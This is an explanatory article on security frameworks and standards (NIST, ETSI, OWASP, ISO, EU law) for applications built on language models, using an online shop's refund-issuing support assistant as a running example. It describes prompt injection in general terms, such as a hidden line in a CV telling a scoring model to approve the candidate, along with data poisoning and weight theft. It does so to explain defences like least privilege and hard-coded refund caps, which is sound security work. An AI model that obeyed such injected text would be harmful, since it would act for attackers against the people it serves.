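# Security frameworks for building AI applications, and the parts of a language-model system that attackers target

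## What is a language-model application made of, and why is it hard to secure?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, trained on text, that continues or answers whatever text it receives. An LLM application is software that combines such a model with other components, such as databases, a user interface and tools. Customer-service chatbots and coding assistants are examples. A tool is a function the model can call to read or change something outside itself. Engineers call an application an agent when it chooses and makes a series of tool calls towards a goal.

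Securing an LLM application means preventing attackers from reading private data, tampering with the system or its data, or taking the service down. These protections are usually called confidentiality, integrity and availability. Standards bodies, government agencies and volunteer groups publish security frameworks to help with this, but their advice is hard to judge without knowing what the application is made of.

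As an example, an online shop might have a support assistant that reads customers' emails, searches the shop's help articles and order records, issues refunds, and replies in HTML, the markup language of web pages. This setup is ordinary. The *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European telecoms standards body ETSI, includes a similar one among its standard scenarios, in which a small retailer's chatbot recommends products and tracks orders. Our example adds refunds, which are important because text the assistant reads can then lead it to pay out money.

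### One email, from inbox to log

A customer emails to say that a kettle arrived cracked, gives the order number and asks for a refund. Ordinary code takes the email from the inbox and starts to fill the context window, which is all the text the model reads at once.

The system prompt goes into the window first. It contains the developer's standing instructions, which customers normally don't see. These might tell the assistant to be polite, refund damaged goods up to a certain value, and pass complaints about injuries to a human. The window also contains descriptions of the tools. Everything in the window that the user does not see is called hidden context. Only the shop's developers should be able to write the system prompt, since editing it changes how the assistant treats every customer. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) therefore recommends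 that developers keep an audit log of changes to it. An attacker who can only read the hidden context still learns the refund rules and the list of tools, and can use them to plan a better attack.

The email itself comes next. A support inbox is meant to accept email from anyone, so an attacker can send text to the model for free, without breaking into anything.

The application now fetches documents to help with the answer, a step called retrieval. It converts the email into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning, and searches a vector store for help articles with similar embeddings. The search returns the article on damaged goods. The application also looks up the order in a normal database.

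Shop staff write the help articles, so an attacker with a staff login could plant a false refund policy that reaches every customer who asks about refunds. *Securing AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (2026), from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a comparable public chatbot where only authorised owners can add documents and someone reviews each addition. The order record is less safe than it looks because, although the shop's own system created it, it includes a delivery note typed by the customer. The internal database therefore contains text from outside the shop. Order records also hold names, addresses and purchases that an attacker might want to read.

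All of this reaches the model as one long run of text. The shop rents its model from an AI company over the internet, so the model weights, the numbers learned during training, stay on that company's servers. The company sets the weights by training the model, and anyone whose text ended up in the training data indirectly influences them. An attacker who altered the weights could change the behaviour of every application that uses them. An attacker who stole them would get an expensive asset without paying for it.

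The model responds with a short piece of structured text containing the name of the refund tool, the order number and an amount. Ordinary code in the shop's application, not the model, parses that text and calls the payment system, using credentials the shop gave it. If those credentials allow a refund on any order to any card, a successful attacker can make the same refunds. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes the impact of such an attack as the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the tools.

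The payment system's confirmation goes back into the context window, and the model writes a reply that apologizes for the kettle, says the refund is on its way, and links to the returns page. Because the reply is HTML, the customer's mail program shows live links and perhaps images from other servers. Anything in the context window can influence the reply, so an attacker could use it to send a message under the shop's name or to extract private data.

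Finally, the application writes a log entry. David C suggests recording enough to spot suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output and every tool call. An attacker will probably need several tries to refine an attack, and failed tool calls can reveal the early attempts. But a log this complete also contains a second copy of the customers' correspondence, which makes it worth stealing. An intruder who can edit the log can also hide the attack.

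The application also relies on servers, software libraries and model files, which the email never visibly touches. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that OWASP, a volunteer community that publishes lists of software risks, includes third-party models, training data and adapters (small add-on sets of weights) in the supply chain, along with conventional software dependencies. Some assistants also have a memory, which consists of notes the application carries from one conversation to the next. The table sorts the parts by what an attacker would go after.

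| Component | In the support assistant | Who can write to it | Security property at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and hidden context | System prompt, tool descriptions, the customer's email | Developers; anyone who sends an email | Integrity of the instructions the model follows; confidentiality of the hidden context |
| Training data, document stores and memory | The model's training text, help articles, order records | The AI company and the authors of its training text; shop staff; customers, through the fields they fill in | Integrity of what the model learns and looks up; confidentiality of customer records |
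| Tools | Order search, refund function | Developers and tool suppliers write the code; the model supplies the order number and amount | Integrity of orders and payments; confidentiality of whatever the tools can read |
| Outputs | The HTML reply | The model, under the influence of everything in the context window | Integrity of the programs that display or act on the output; confidentiality of the data in it |
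| Model files, libraries and servers | The rented model, the shop's code libraries, its hosting | The AI company, library maintainers, hosting firms | Integrity of weights and code; confidentiality of weights; availability of the whole service |

### Why ordinary software security does not cover it

Much of ordinary software security carries over to AI applications. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), written for the US standards institute NIST, starts from the point that AI systems inherit much of the same risk as any other digital system. The shop still needs patched servers and encrypted records. The new security problems start in the context window.

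SQL injection is an older, comparable problem. A shop's search box passes a visitor's words to a database in the query language SQL. If careless code pastes those words directly into the query, a visitor can type a fragment of SQL instead of a product name and make the database run it. Programmers can reliably prevent this with a parameterised query, which has a blank where the visitor's words will go. The database fixes what the query will do before filling in the blank, and it treats the words only as a value. If someone types an entire SQL command into the box, the database searches for a product with that name.

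A context window has no such blank. As David C explains, an LLM makes no internal distinction between data and instructions. It only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far, which includes both the shop's refund rules and the stranger's email. In David C's example, a recruiter uses a tool to score CVs, and one candidate has hidden a line in theirs telling the model to approve the application. This kind of attack is called prompt injection, meaning input that makes a model act against the developer's intent.

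Developers can try to rebuild the separation by marking the email off with tags, training models to rank the developer's instructions above anything in the data, or running a detector over incoming text. David C accepts that these techniques make attacks harder, but sees them as an overlay on a technology that does not make the distinction itself. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo takes the same view in an article on OWASP's 2026 risk list, published by the software-security firm ReversingLabs. He says each mitigation lowers the probability that an attack succeeds, but none brings it to zero. In the same article, Steve Wilson, who founded the list, rejects the earlier assumption that prompt injection was comparable to SQL injection and could be largely prevented with enough care.

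This argument from how the models work supports only the conclusion that nobody can promise an injection will fail. How often injections succeed against a good model with good defences is a separate, empirical question. David C is similarly cautious, writing that the attack "may never be totally mitigated".

David C prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges on their behalf. An assistant that reads strangers' emails and can issue refunds fits this description well.

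The second difficulty is that nobody can read a model the way a reviewer reads code. An engineer can go through the shop's refund function line by line, but the model's behaviour comes from weights produced by training, and Booth and colleagues warn that some models are too complex to inspect thoroughly. They add that developers can track versions of the source code that defines a model quite well, but the final weights exist only after training, and the record of how they were produced is incomplete. Since reading the weights won't show whether the model will follow the refund policy, the shop has to test it.

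Testing a language-model application provides less assurance than testing ordinary software. A model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, and applications commonly pick among them with some randomness, so the same email can draw different replies. NCSC-IE contrasts this with traditional systems, which follow predetermined logic. Suppose a malicious email works one time in 200 and each attempt is independent. A tester who sends it 20 times has a 0.995^20, or about 90%, chance of seeing nothing wrong. An attacker who sends it 1,000 times has a 1 − 0.995^1000, or more than 99%, chance of succeeding at least once, and can also reword it.

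### The vocabulary of defence

A threat model describes who might attack a system, what they want and how they could get it. Teams draw one up during design, before writing code. NCSC-IE's threat model for its public chatbot covers the internet-facing interface, hostile users, the servers that run the model, the weights, the document pipeline, the vector store, the identity system and the links to other databases.

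NIST's glossary defines an attack surface as the set of points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter the system, affect it or extract data from it. The shop's attack surface includes the inbox, the help-article editor and the delivery-note field, and every new tool enlarges it.

A trust boundary is a point where data from a less trusted source enters a more trusted part of a system. The email crosses one when it enters the context window. The model's output crosses another when it becomes a refund, and teams overlook that one more easily. Once the context window contains a stranger's text, the model's output deserves no more trust than the stranger does. In Help Net Security's *LLMs are everywhere in your stack and every layer brings new risk*, James Wickett, chief executive of DryRun Security, similarly says that teams have to stop thinking of the model as the brain and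 treat it as untrusted compute.

A control is a specific safeguard, such as an access rule, a spending cap or an approval step. Code that rejects any refund larger than the price of the order is a control, and it works the same way whatever text the model produces. An instruction in the system prompt to keep refunds within that price is a request that the model may not follow. Dave Hayes of the identity company FusionAuth, also quoted by ReversingLabs, says that permissions can be deterministic even when the model is probabilistic.

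Least privilege means giving each person, program or model only the access its task needs. NIST's *least privilege* entry includes processes that act on behalf of users, as the assistant does. David C relays a version for LLMs, from an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, in which a model's privileges drop to those of a given party while it processes information from that party. While the kettle email is in the context window, the assistant could look up only that customer's orders and send a refund only to the card used for the purchase. An instruction to refund a different card would fail even if the model produced the tool call. The rule depends on knowing who the party is, and a sender's address is easy to forge, so the shop first needs an ordinary identity check.

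The advice in OWASP's 2026 list rests on the same idea. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's account of the list, quotes its central recommendation, which is to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when the model is fooled, rather than try to make a model that cannot be fooled. In the announcement by the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), Wilson likewise calls for enforceable controls around what AI systems can "access, decide and do".

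Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, agrees in principle but told ReversingLabs that teams will misread the advice and add more gates and approval steps. He argues that an agent generates its behaviour afresh on every run, so nobody can approve it in advance, and that fast feedback on failures will do more good. His worry is fair for agents with open-ended work but less persuasive for refunds, because the cap takes only a few lines of code and feedback arrives after the money has been paid out.

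### Who can secure which part

Booth and colleagues distinguish between the model producer, which develops the model; the system producer, which builds software with it; and the acquirer, which obtains a product or service that uses AI. The shop is a system producer because it built the assistant around a rented model. If it had bought the assistant ready-made, the vendor would be the system producer and the shop would be the acquirer. One organisation can hold several of these roles.

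With a rented model, only the model producer can protect the original training data and the weights. Booth and colleagues ask it to store the two separately, monitor both for tampering and restrict access to the weights. The model producer can also train the model to resist manipulation, but it can't tell whether a shop using the model has forgotten to cap refunds. The system producer controls the prompts, the retrieval, the tools and their credentials, the handling of outputs and the log, but it can't inspect the rented model. An acquirer controls less. It can decide which mailboxes and records to connect, which staff get accounts, what limits to set where the product allows it, and what to demand in the contract. Booth and colleagues suggest an agreement that states who is responsible for each practice and how they will show they have done it.

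Who is responsible for securing each part of the system depends on where the model is hosted. In NCSC-IE's scenario, a government department runs an open-source model on a private cloud to keep control of citizens' queries. The department must then protect the weights, maintain the servers and track newly disclosed flaws. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI says AI supply chains rest on computing capacity, on models and software libraries, and on data, with different organisations behind each.

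ETSI's baseline standard divides the roles differently, into developers, system operators, data custodians, end-users, and other people and systems that the AI affects. The data custodian, who controls data permissions and integrity, is a useful addition. In the shop, this may be whoever maintains the help articles, who might not know that the assistant reads them. The standard also requires developers to tell system operators about threats the developers cannot resolve, so that operators can plan for them. The shared context window is one such threat. The model producer can reduce the risk but cannot remove it, so the shop has to enforce the refund cap in its own code.

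## Which security frameworks exist, and what is each kind for?

*Appendix D. Key Sources and Recommended Reading*, part of an AI security guide from the US research organisation RAND, lists 23 documents under AI security frameworks and standards. They include an international standard for running a company's security programme, a database of attacks on AI and advice from cloud providers to their customers. A team needs to know what each one is for before choosing among them.

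When the online shop builds its support assistant, its programmers can follow development practices, which cover how to write, test and release software securely. Booth and colleagues' guide, NIST SP 800-218A, describes such practices. A baseline standard sets minimum security requirements for any AI system, so the shop can also hold its suppliers to them. Examples are ETSI's baseline requirements (EN 304 223) and the UK government's code of practice for AI cyber security.

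The shop also has to decide whether an assistant should issue refunds at all, who is responsible for its mistakes and how much loss the business can bear. Frameworks for organisation-wide risk management cover these decisions. Examples are NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF) and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile does the same for cybersecurity alone. The shop then has to pick safeguards, which it can find listed in control catalogues. NIST publishes a general catalogue, SP 800-53, and is writing overlays that adapt it to AI. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, publishes a catalogue for AI called the AI Controls Matrix.

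Risk lists and attack databases describe what can go wrong. OWASP's list of ten risks for LLM applications names the weaknesses to check first, while ATLAS, from the US non-profit MITRE, catalogues attackers' techniques. Some documents also recommend safeguards. ISO/IEC 27090, a standard new in October 2026, does so for each attack it describes. Laws differ from all of these because a public authority can punish a company that ignores them.

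| Job | Framework | Publisher | First issued; current version | Audience | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development practices | SP 800-218A | NIST | 2024; first version | Model producers, system producers, acquirers | Voluntary |
| Baseline standard | EN 304 223 | ETSI | 2025 | Developers, operators, data custodians | Voluntary |
| Baseline standard | AI cyber security code of practice | UK government | 2025 | Developers and operators | Voluntary |
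| Risk management | AI RMF | NIST | 2023; 1.0, under revision | Anyone who designs, develops or uses AI | Voluntary |
| Risk management | ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO and IEC | 2023; first edition | Anyone who provides, develops or uses AI | Voluntary, certifiable |
| Risk management | SAIF | Google | 2023; 2.0 (2025) | Companies that build or use AI | Voluntary |
| Risk management | Cyber AI Profile, now Cyber SI Profile | NIST | Preliminary draft, December 2025 | Organisations with a cybersecurity programme | Draft; voluntary for most |
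| Control catalogue | SP 800-53 | NIST | 2005; revision 5, release 5.2.0 | US agencies, their contractors, others by choice | Binding on agencies and many contractors |
| Control catalogue | Overlays for AI systems | NIST | Concept paper (2025), outline (January 2026) | Organisations that already use SP 800-53 | In preparation |
| Control catalogue | AI Controls Matrix | Cloud Security Alliance | 2025; 1.1 (June 2026) | Cloud and AI providers and their customers | Voluntary, with an assurance programme |
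| Risk list | Top 10 for LLM applications | OWASP | 2023; 2026 list | Application developers | Voluntary |
| Risk list with safeguards | ISO/IEC 27090 | ISO and IEC | October 2026; first edition | Anyone who develops or uses AI | Voluntary guidance |
| Attack database | ATLAS | MITRE | 2021; MITRE updates it continually | Security teams | Voluntary |
| Law | AI Act | European Union | 2024; amended July 2026 | Providers and users of AI in the EU | Binding |
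| Law | Cyber Resilience Act | European Union | 2024 | Makers and sellers of connected products | Binding |

Contracts can make voluntary documents compulsory. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* gives the example of SP 800-53, which US procurement rules and FedRAMP, the federal approval scheme for cloud services, require contractors to implement. Companies also face softer pressure, since customers, investors and regulators tend to see those that follow NIST's cybersecurity guidance as more secure and responsible, according to Goodwin Procter's *AI Risk Meets Cyber Governance* (2026).

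### Risk management across an organisation

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* presents the AI RMF as a voluntary way to build trustworthiness into AI products, which covers safety, privacy and fairness as well as security. NIST wrote the framework over 18 months with more than 240 organisations. It has four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Under Govern, an organisation sets policies and assigns responsibility. Under Map, it works out what the system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. Under Measure, it tests for those risks, and under Manage, it decides which to reduce, accept or avoid. *NIST AI RMF Targets Frontier Risk After Slowdown Call* (Chen, 2026) recommends using these functions to catch risks before a model reaches production.

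At the shop, mapping would show that strangers can write to the model through the inbox. Measuring could include repeatedly sending it hostile emails. The shop might then cap refunds or remove the refund tool. The AI RMF contains nothing as specific as a refund cap, and it refers readers to other NIST frameworks for cybersecurity (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*).

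NIST is revising its *AI RMF 1.0* (2023). According to a notice on the document, the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 instructed the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. None of these topics concerns the security of an LLM application, so removing them gives a security team no reason to wait for the new version.

ISO/IEC 42001 covers similar ground, but an outside auditor can certify a company against it. According to *ISO 42001 Explained*, by the certification body DQS, the standard suits organisations of any size or sector. It describes a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and regular reviews through which a company runs its AI work. Davies, in *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, notes that a company seeking certification has to follow all the main clauses. But the company can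 select among the controls in the annex, and it does so in a document called a Statement of Applicability. CyberSaint's *What is ISO 42001 Certification?* counts 38 of these controls under nine objectives. Two certified suppliers can therefore have quite different safeguards, and a customer comparing them should ask for both statements.

CyberSaint, which sells compliance software, also stresses that the certificate covers how an organisation manages AI, not the safety of any particular model. The shop could hold the certificate and still run an assistant that prompt injection can fool, provided it had assessed the risk and recorded its decision. The certificate's value also depends on who issued it. ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025) sets rules for certification bodies, including how much time an audit needs and how to suspend or withdraw a certificate.

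ISO/IEC 27090, which ISO/IEC (2026) published on 14 October 2026, gives companies advice on particular attacks. ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, an independent commentary, lists at least a dozen threats that the standard covers, including data poisoning, model theft and prompt injection. Each gets about a page on the attack, its possible consequences and how to detect and mitigate it. An annex maps the attacks to the stages of a system's life cycle and to the assets at risk. The standard largely leaves out accidents and insiders. A page per threat is enough to brief a manager or draw up a test plan, but an engineer configuring the refund tool will need more detail.

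Google, which trains models, builds applications and runs the servers underneath, announced SAIF in June 2023 with six elements. Companies should extend their existing security to AI, include AI in their monitoring and incident response, and automate defences. They should also keep controls consistent across platforms, adjust them as tests and incidents reveal problems, and judge each AI system's risk within the business process around it. Google later added a map that divides an AI system into data, infrastructure, model and application, and separates the risks a model's creator must handle from those that fall to companies building on the model. This separation of responsibilities fits the shop, which rents a model it cannot inspect. Version 2.0, from October 2025, extends SAIF to agents, which should have identifiable human controllers, limited powers and observable actions.

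### The draft Cyber AI Profile

The Cybersecurity Framework is NIST's general guide to cyber risk. Version 2.0 lists desired outcomes, such as encrypted stored data, under six functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. Each organisation chooses how to achieve these outcomes. Community profiles add advice on the outcomes for particular sectors or technologies, and the Cyber AI Profile does so for AI.

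Megas and colleagues look at the outcomes from three angles. Secure concerns the AI systems an organisation uses, Defend the use of AI in cyber defence, and Thwart attackers who use AI themselves. The shop's assistant belongs under Secure. Covington's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists customer-service organisations among NIST's examples for that angle. Goodwin Procter highlights a recommendation under Govern that staff know which business outcomes rely on AI and be able to respond when the AI makes a mistake. For the shop, this could mean that someone in accounts knows the assistant issues refunds and can switch it off.

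The draft also gives each outcome a priority from 1 to 3 for each angle. NIST received more than 1,400 comments on the draft, and many readers found these numbers unclear. In April 2026, NIST said in its *Discussion Essay* (2026) that it would prefer to drop them, because priorities differ between sectors, go out of date quickly and could conflict with those in other profiles. These are good reasons for a document that both hospitals and retailers will use, but small teams would lose ready-made guidance on where to start.

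A dispute over wording matters more for LLM applications. Where NIST found that AI made no difference to an outcome, its draft said that standard cybersecurity practices apply. NIST's example is encryption, which works the same way for model weights as for any other stored data. Some commenters objected that the phrase could hide real differences, such as prompt attacks and the theft of weights. NIST now prefers to write "No AI-specific cybersecurity program considerations were identified". It considered a longer definition that also reminded organisations to protect the "output and action channels" of AI systems, but preferred to leave the reminder out. The longer version would serve the shop better, because the refund call is an action channel that a team could easily overlook.

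These were proposals for discussion. In mid-November 2026, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* still listed the project's status as "Reviewing Comments" and offered no draft later than the one from December 2025. The profile's name changed because an executive order of 29 September 2026 directed US agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". Documents from before the order keep their old titles, so a search for only one name will miss some of them.

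### Adapting a control to an AI system

The Cybersecurity Framework lists results to achieve, and SP 800-53 lists the safeguards, called controls, that produce them, each with a code and a requirement. NIST also publishes baselines, which are preselected sets of controls for systems where a breach would do low, moderate or high damage. An overlay adjusts the selection for a particular technology. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, an overlay can add controls, change their wording, supply guidance or fill in values that SP 800-53 leaves open, such as how often to scan for vulnerabilities.

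NIST proposed control overlays for AI in August 2025. Campus Technology's *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (2025) reports that the concept paper describes AI risks as distinct from those of traditional software. A month later, in *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays*, Pillitteri and Vassilev (2025) told an online audience that the controls would be largely similar to those for any software. These statements are compatible because an established control, such as restricting who can change the model file, can address a new risk, such as someone tampering with the model. In their example, Pillitteri and Vassilev match the risk of model poisoning, the deliberate corruption of a model, to familiar controls such as least privilege, integrity checks and supply-chain rules. An organisation would then compare that list with the controls it already has and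 fill the gaps.

Least privilege, AC-06 in the catalogue, shows how the adaptation works. The only worked version for AI so far is in NIST's (2026) annotated outline for predictive AI, which forecasts outcomes from past data, such as when a machine will fail. The outline keeps the requirement unchanged and adds guidance on applying it. NIST advises organisations to work out the minimum access that models and data pipelines need, as well as people. It suggests giving the training pipeline, the service that runs the model and any monitoring agents separate identities, and limiting service accounts to specific datasets, model files and computing resources. The entry also cites two poisoning attacks from NIST's catalogue of attacks on AI.

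An LLM version would have to cover more attacks. The generative AI risks that Pillitteri and Vassilev list include indirect prompt injection, where the hostile instruction arrives in content the model reads, and the compromise of connected resources. NIST has not yet written this version, but the shop could apply the same method itself. It would give the assistant its own identity in the payment system instead of a staff member's login. That identity's permissions would enforce the limits on refunds and customer records from the kettle example. The requirement would still be AC-06, so an auditor who already checks that control would know what evidence to ask for.

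Some of the predictive-AI guidance would mislead a team that copied it. To detect unauthorised commands, NIST suggests parsing incoming data for system commands, much as programs do to spot SQL injection. That may work for sensor readings. An LLM, however, can act on an instruction in ordinary prose, and no parser can recognise every way of phrasing one. NIST also proposes a control that restricts inputs to trusted sources, which a public support inbox can't satisfy. (The codes of both controls begin with SI, which here stands for System and Information Integrity and has nothing to do with the executive order.)

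The outline contains 11 sample controls. It adds guidance to all of them, and for the one on vulnerability scanning it also specifies scanning at deployment and after significant changes to the model or its pipeline. Six of the 11 are outside the moderate baseline, a set of nearly 300 controls that NIST assumes the organisation already has in place. A federal agency may well have them, but a small organisation is unlikely to.

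### What exists today

NIST plans overlays for five use cases: generative AI (including LLM assistants), predictive AI, single agents, multi-agent systems, and AI developers. Pillitteri and Vassilev describe the generative case as covering internal users who summarise or analyse data, with retrieval from company files, the web or both. The shop's assistant reads strangers' emails and issues refunds, so it would also need the guidance on agents, which comes last in the planned order.

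The schedule has slipped. NIST first hoped to issue a public draft early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. By January 2026 it was planning to release drafts of an overview and the predictive-AI overlay by the end of June, and to finish the whole series in 2027. The project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists only the concept paper and the January outline. NIST last updated that page on 20 October 2026, when it renamed the project under the executive order. By then it had not released even a draft LLM overlay.

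The taxonomy of attacks behind the overlays is changing too. NIST builds the overlays by matching controls to the 2025 version, and *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) is a draft of its successor. In a bulletin, NIST (2026) describes the draft as focused on agents, with an index of attacks on them, and invites comments until 18 December 2026. The new taxonomy should help with the agent overlays, although NIST may have to redo some of the matching.

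A team that wants a catalogue of AI controls now can use the Cloud Security Alliance's matrix. The group's *AI Controls Matrix v1* (2025) describes the first version as an extension of its older matrix for cloud services. That version had 243 control objectives in 18 domains, and version 1.1 has 247. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026) puts more emphasis on the accompanying material, which helps organisations assess themselves, prepare for audits and map the controls to other standards. Campus Technology's *Cloud Security Alliance Expands Focus on Governance and Assurance for Agentic AI* (2026) lists ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI RMF among those standards. With such a mapping, a supplier can often reuse evidence from one assessment in another.

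The alliance also runs an assurance programme, STAR for AI, and plans to add an annex on catastrophic AI risks. It has scheduled pilot assessments for the first half of 2027 and public registry entries for the second half. As of May 2026 it had not published the text of the annex's controls, so the annex can't yet guide design.

### What the law requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have appropriate cybersecurity throughout their life. They must resist attempts by outsiders to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, the provider also needs measures against poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components, inputs that cause a model to make mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. The article does not name prompt injection, but such attacks fit its general wording. The Act leaves the choice of measures to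 the provider.

High-risk is a legal category that depends mainly on what the system is for. David C's CV-scoring tool would qualify because the Act lists recruitment among its high-risk uses, but an assistant that answers customers and refunds kettles normally would not. A company that builds a CV-scoring tool for its own hiring counts as the provider and has to meet Article 15 itself.

The duty does not apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026 for most listed uses, including recruitment. An amendment that came into force six days earlier moved the date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The National Law Review reported both dates in July 2026. Since August 2025, the Act has separately required companies that train the most capable general-purpose models to protect those models and the infrastructure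 they run on. The shop can't fulfil that duty for them or rely on it to secure the refund tool.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not establish compliance with the EU AI Act. For some standards, EU law grants a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities presume that a company following the standard meets the matching legal requirement. CyberSaint notes that ISO/IEC 42001 does not have this effect under the AI Act. Buyers could easily assume otherwise, because ISO/IEC 42001 is now also a European standard, and SIST (2026), Slovenia's standards institute, sells it as one.

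The Cyber Resilience Act applies to connected hardware and software on the EU market, whether or not it contains AI. Manufacturers must release products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, ship them with secure default settings, keep a list of software components and provide security updates. Since 11 September 2026 they have had to report a vulnerability within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting it. Most of the other duties start on 11 December 2027.

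Whether the Cyber Resilience Act applies to an LLM application depends on how the company supplies it. If the shop runs the assistant on its own servers and sells it to nobody, it has put no product on the market and the Act doesn't apply. The Act covers a vendor that sells the same assistant as an installable app, including the vendor's online processing if the app needs it to work. It generally doesn't cover a service that customers reach only through a website. If a product is also a high-risk AI system, meeting the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements can count towards Article 15 of the AI Act, provided the manufacturer's declaration of conformity shows that the product reaches the level of protection the AI Act requires.

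## What do secure-development frameworks tell a team to do?

A team that builds AI software can use NIST's Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), together with its supplement for AI, and ETSI's baseline standard, EN 304 223. The SSDF is a set of practices that each team adapts to its own risks, while EN 304 223 is a list of requirements that an outsider can check. NIST gives more detailed advice on protecting a model during training. ETSI covers more of what happens once customers are using the software and it starts to receive emails from strangers.

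### NIST's four groups of practices

The SSDF applies to all software, with or without AI. The first version dates from 2020, and NIST released version 1.1 in February 2022. On the project's web page, NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework SSDF*, the practices fall into four groups:

- **Prepare the Organization (PO).** A company writes down its security requirements, assigns roles, trains staff and secures the computers on which it builds software.
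- **Protect the Software (PS).** It restricts who can change the code, gives customers a way to check that a release is genuine, and archives each release.
- **Produce Well-Secured Software (PW).** This is the largest group and runs from threat modelling through coding and testing to safe default settings.
- **Respond to Vulnerabilities (RV).** After release, the company looks for remaining flaws, fixes them and traces their causes so that it doesn't repeat the mistake.

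Version 1.1 has 19 practices, divided into 42 tasks. Practice PW.4, for example, is to reuse well-secured software instead of writing everything from scratch. One of its tasks, PW.4.4, is to verify that outside components meet the company's requirements for as long as the company uses them. NIST suggests ways to do this, such as scanning automatically for known vulnerabilities or checking digital signatures, which show who issued a file and whether anyone has altered it since. It also lists the matching passages in other standards.

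The suggestions are optional. NIST describes the result it wants and leaves the method to the team, so the framework works for a two-person start-up as well as a bank. NIST also leaves each organisation to define terms such as "qualified person" and "well-secured". Two suppliers can therefore both claim to follow the SSDF after doing very different amounts of work. CIS and SAFECode (2026), two software-security organisations, try to address this problem with an assessment guide that matches the framework's practices to roles in a company and to records that an assessor can ask to see. The July 2026 edition also covers applications that contain AI.

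### What NIST adds for AI

SP 800-218A, published in July 2024, is a community profile that adds advice on AI to the SSDF's table of practices. President Biden had requested it in his 2023 executive order on AI. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but NIST still lists the profile as a final publication on its project page.

Booth and colleagues add six tasks to the base framework's 42 and comment on most of the original ones. They have nothing to add for AI on ten tasks, including the one on choosing secure default settings. They mark each comment as a recommendation, a consideration or a note, and rate each task high, medium or low priority. The base framework has no priority ratings, so the profile is more useful to a team that can't do everything at once.

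Four of the six new tasks have high priority. One of these, PO.5.3, is to continuously monitor the environments where developers build and train models. An intruder there could change a model before its release, and inspecting the weights later would probably not reveal the change. Booth and colleagues recommend tools that raise an alert when activity involving a model "passes a risk threshold", but they let each organisation set the threshold.

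Under PS.1.2, a team should protect the data used to train and test a model from unauthorised access and changes. This includes data for fine-tuning, which is further training for a narrower purpose. The team should continuously monitor the data's integrity, and also its confidentiality if the data is not public. The profile suggests keeping the data after training if feasible, because the team may need it to find the cause of a flaw discovered later in the model.

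PS.1.3 does the same for the weights. Besides separate storage and restricted access, Booth and colleagues recommend extra safeguards in proportion to the risk. Their examples include encryption, approval by several people, computers with no network connection, and cryptographic hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file that change if anyone alters it. Under a neighbouring task on code storage, they write: "Permit indirect access only to model weights." Staff and programs would send requests to a service that runs the model, but could not open or copy the weights file themselves. Booth and colleagues also ask organisations to consider preventing all human access to the weights.

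The remaining three tasks make up a new practice, PW.3, on checking data before use:

- **PW.3.1 (high priority)** is to analyse the data for signs of poisoning, tampering, bias and too little variety, and to reduce the risks found. Methods include filtering, fact-checking and searching for anomalies, and the team might also have a person examine the data.
- **PW.3.2 (medium)** is to record the data's provenance, meaning where it came from and what has happened to it since. If nobody knows, the team should record that too.
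- **PW.3.3 (medium)** is to include examples of attacks in the training and testing data, so that the model gets better at resisting them.

None of these checks guarantees clean data. Booth and colleagues accept that a team can't always verify provenance, and a well-made poisoned document may not look anomalous. The label PW.3 can cause confusion because the base framework used it for a practice on third-party software that NIST has since merged into PW.4. A contract that cites "PW.3" should also name the document.

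For a company that rents its model, the more useful advice is in the comments on existing tasks. The company should test an acquired model before use, and again whenever it is retrained or given a new data source. It should log, analyse and validate all inputs and outputs, and clean or discard any problematic ones that a filter can detect. It should also decide in advance when to stop using a model or return to an earlier version. Booth and colleagues suggest being ready to stop at any time and continue by other means, which for a support desk would probably mean having people answer the emails.

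The profile's main limit is its scope. It covers building a model and building a model into other software, but excludes deployment, operation and most data management. The monitoring in PO.5.3 therefore applies to development environments, not to a live assistant. The data tasks cover what a team uses to train or test a model, but not the help articles that an application retrieves while answering a customer. The profile doesn't keep strictly to this scope, since its advice to log and analyse every input and output makes most sense for a system already in use. Still, none of its tasks deals with what a live assistant may do through its tools, which determines how much damage a successful prompt injection can do.

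### The unfinished update

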